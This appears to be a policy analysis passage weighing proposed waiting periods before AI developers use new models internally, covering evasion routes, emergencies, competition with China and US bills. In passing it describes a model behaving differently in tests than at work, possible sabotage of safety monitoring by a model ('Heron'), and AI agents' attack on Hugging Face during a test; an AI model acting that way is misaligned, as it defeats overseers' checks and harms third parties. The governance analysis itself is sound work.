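Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced it. The table shows when they could have started under each rule, assuming the waiting periods began that day.

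| Rule | Work it would have delayed | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, 10 days | Everything beyond safety testing | 6 March |
| Anthropic's experiment, 14 days | Capabilities research | 10 March |
| Amodei, 60 to 90 days | Capabilities research | 25 April to 25 May |
| Wang, 90 days | Everything beyond safety testing | 25 May |
| AI Futures Project, 9 months | AI research | 24 November |
| Brinton | Research and development | On public release, which had not happened by late June |

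A 10-day wait would have left Anthropic's staff 32 of the 42 days with Mythos Preview before the announcement. With a 90-day wait, outside partners would have had the model for almost seven weeks before staff could use it in their work.

Ten days would have given the testers many more completions to examine than the 24 hours they had. At the illustrative rate of 10,000 completions a day, they would almost certainly have seen a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of completions. The chance of seeing one that occurs in 0.0002% is about 18% after 10 days and 83% after 90. But these figures assume that the model behaves in tests as it does at work, and that assumption was the main weakness of Anthropic's check.

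Ten days is short by the standards of outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Ten calendar days include at most eight business days. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent about three of those weeks actively evaluating it.

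If the nine-month rule had applied in February 2026, Anthropic's AI researchers could have used only models that had finished training by about 24 May 2025. That would have excluded Opus 4.6, which was still an early snapshot in January 2026, so customers would have had a better model for AI research than Anthropic's own researchers.

### How a company could get around the rules

A fingerprint proves which model a company filed, but not that staff are using only that model. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any such rule by doing the prohibited work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. He wants companies to report regularly how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors to verify the reports. If an auditor can account for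 nearly all of a company's computers, the company has few left on which it could run an unfiled model undetected.

Under Wang's rule, a team that wanted Heron early could also call an ordinary engineering project a safety test, especially since good tests resemble real work. Anthropic's wait has a similar problem, because capabilities research is hard to separate from safety research. If Heron speeds up the software that runs experiments, it helps both.

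Brinton's rule looks easier to check because anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but it would have to require a genuine release of essentially the same model. Otherwise, a company could offer the model to the public at an absurdly high price, or sell a version that refuses many requests while its researchers use a helpful-only one. Under the nine-month rule, a company could keep increasing an old model's effective abilities without changing its weights, by giving it better tools and letting it work longer on each problem.

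### Emergencies and repairs

Wang's proposal includes an emergency clause that would let the auditor approve early use of one named snapshot, but only to respond to a specific incident. The authorities would then confirm or revoke the decision. She gives the example of a developer that has just finished a corrected model and needs it at once to fight off another AI that is doing harm.

Ordinary repairs are harder to accommodate under a mandatory wait. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training several times after incidents, and each changed snapshot would have had a new fingerprint, which would have started a new wait. Staff would have had to go back to an older model or keep using the faulty snapshot until the wait ended. A company might accept this for 10 days, but a 90-day wait would give it a strong reason to put up with faults. Wang considers starting the clock from an earlier snapshot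 that is sufficiently similar. This would solve the problem if someone independent decided what counts as similar, since a small change in training can introduce a fault as well as remove one.

Rules that restrict only AI research would cause less trouble in an emergency, because staff could still use their newest model to find an intruder or fix a security flaw.

### Safety research during the wait

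Anthropic's 14-day wait does not apply to safety research, so Heron could immediately start writing the monitoring software for its successor. The wait therefore does little to protect Anthropic from sabotage of its safety work, although it may slow capabilities research.

Wang's rule does the opposite. Researchers can test the new model during the wait but can't use it to do safety research. Losing that work seems reasonable for a 10-day wait. A nine-month wait that also covered safety research would be much harder to defend, because researchers would be trying to control new models with the help of much weaker ones.

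None of these proposals would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test at the time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final snapshot couldn't have caught the problem, since it arose much earlier in development. Wang's rule would improve on this by having companies test snapshots throughout training, but the exemption for safety testing would still allow a company to run a dangerous model in a badly sealed test on the first day.

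### Pressure to release too early

Under Brinton's rule, a company would lose research time for every day it held a model back from the public, which would give it a strong reason to cut its release tests short. Once the model was out, rivals could use it for their own research. A model too dangerous for the public may still be safe enough for AI research, although Brinton's title suggests otherwise. For example, a model that gives excellent advice on biological weapons might be safe for a few vetted researchers to use but dangerous if millions of strangers had access to it.

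Governments can also delay a release. AI Futures Project mentions that the United States put export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. Under Brinton's rule, officials who blocked a release to prevent misuse by customers would also stop the company from using the model in its own research. The rule would prevent models from accumulating inside the company, but it would make each release decision more consequential and more political.

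A long wait that applies only to the developer could give its competitors an advantage. If a company can release a model on day 42 but can't use it for research until day 90, a competitor could spend the seven weeks in between using that model to improve its own. Lawmakers could avoid this by extending the restriction to customers who do frontier AI research, an approach Lifland and Dean call a uniform lag.

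### Competition with China

A 10-day delay would hardly affect the American lead over China. But if Chinese developers are only a few months behind, a nine-month delay could let them do research with better models than American companies were allowed to use.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI gets better at research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments. But this advantage would shrink if China pooled its computers while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls on chips failed, and Parrack discusses both objections.

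Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This argument supports the nine-month rule better than Brinton's. If companies responded to Brinton's rule by releasing models sooner, Chinese developers could learn from those models' outputs earlier.

Lifland doesn't think a slowdown in the United States alone would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

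### Whether the federal proposals reach internal use

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were circulating in the US Congress on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The power to block models could greatly affect internal use if it covers models that a company never tries to release.

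| Proposal | What it would do | Reach into internal use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | The approval requirement applies only to release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Yes, through oversight and limits on growth | Discussion draft |
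| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Set up evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Only as far as the power to block extends | Not law |
| White House accord | Have companies set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | Yes, through audits and internal controls, but without a gate | Voluntary; in effect at six companies |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to a model's release, so it could leave dangerous models in use inside companies. If the regulator refused to approve Heron, the requirement alone wouldn't stop the developer's researchers from using it.

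The SAFE AI Act would regulate activity inside the companies more than the other proposals would. Government evaluators could watch how staff use Heron, and a limit on the growth of capabilities would apply whether or not the developer planned to release anything. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the draft immediately.

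The White House accord, which companies signed on 29 September, is the only one of the four already in operation. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to have safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could include a check before internal use, but auditors examine a company's practices, and the company would still decide when staff may start using a model.

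In his essay, Amodei says he wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. He also wants the government to be able to block either step if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports giving the government that power. He expects officials to face contested judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is still poor, but he prefers that to leaving the decision with the companies.
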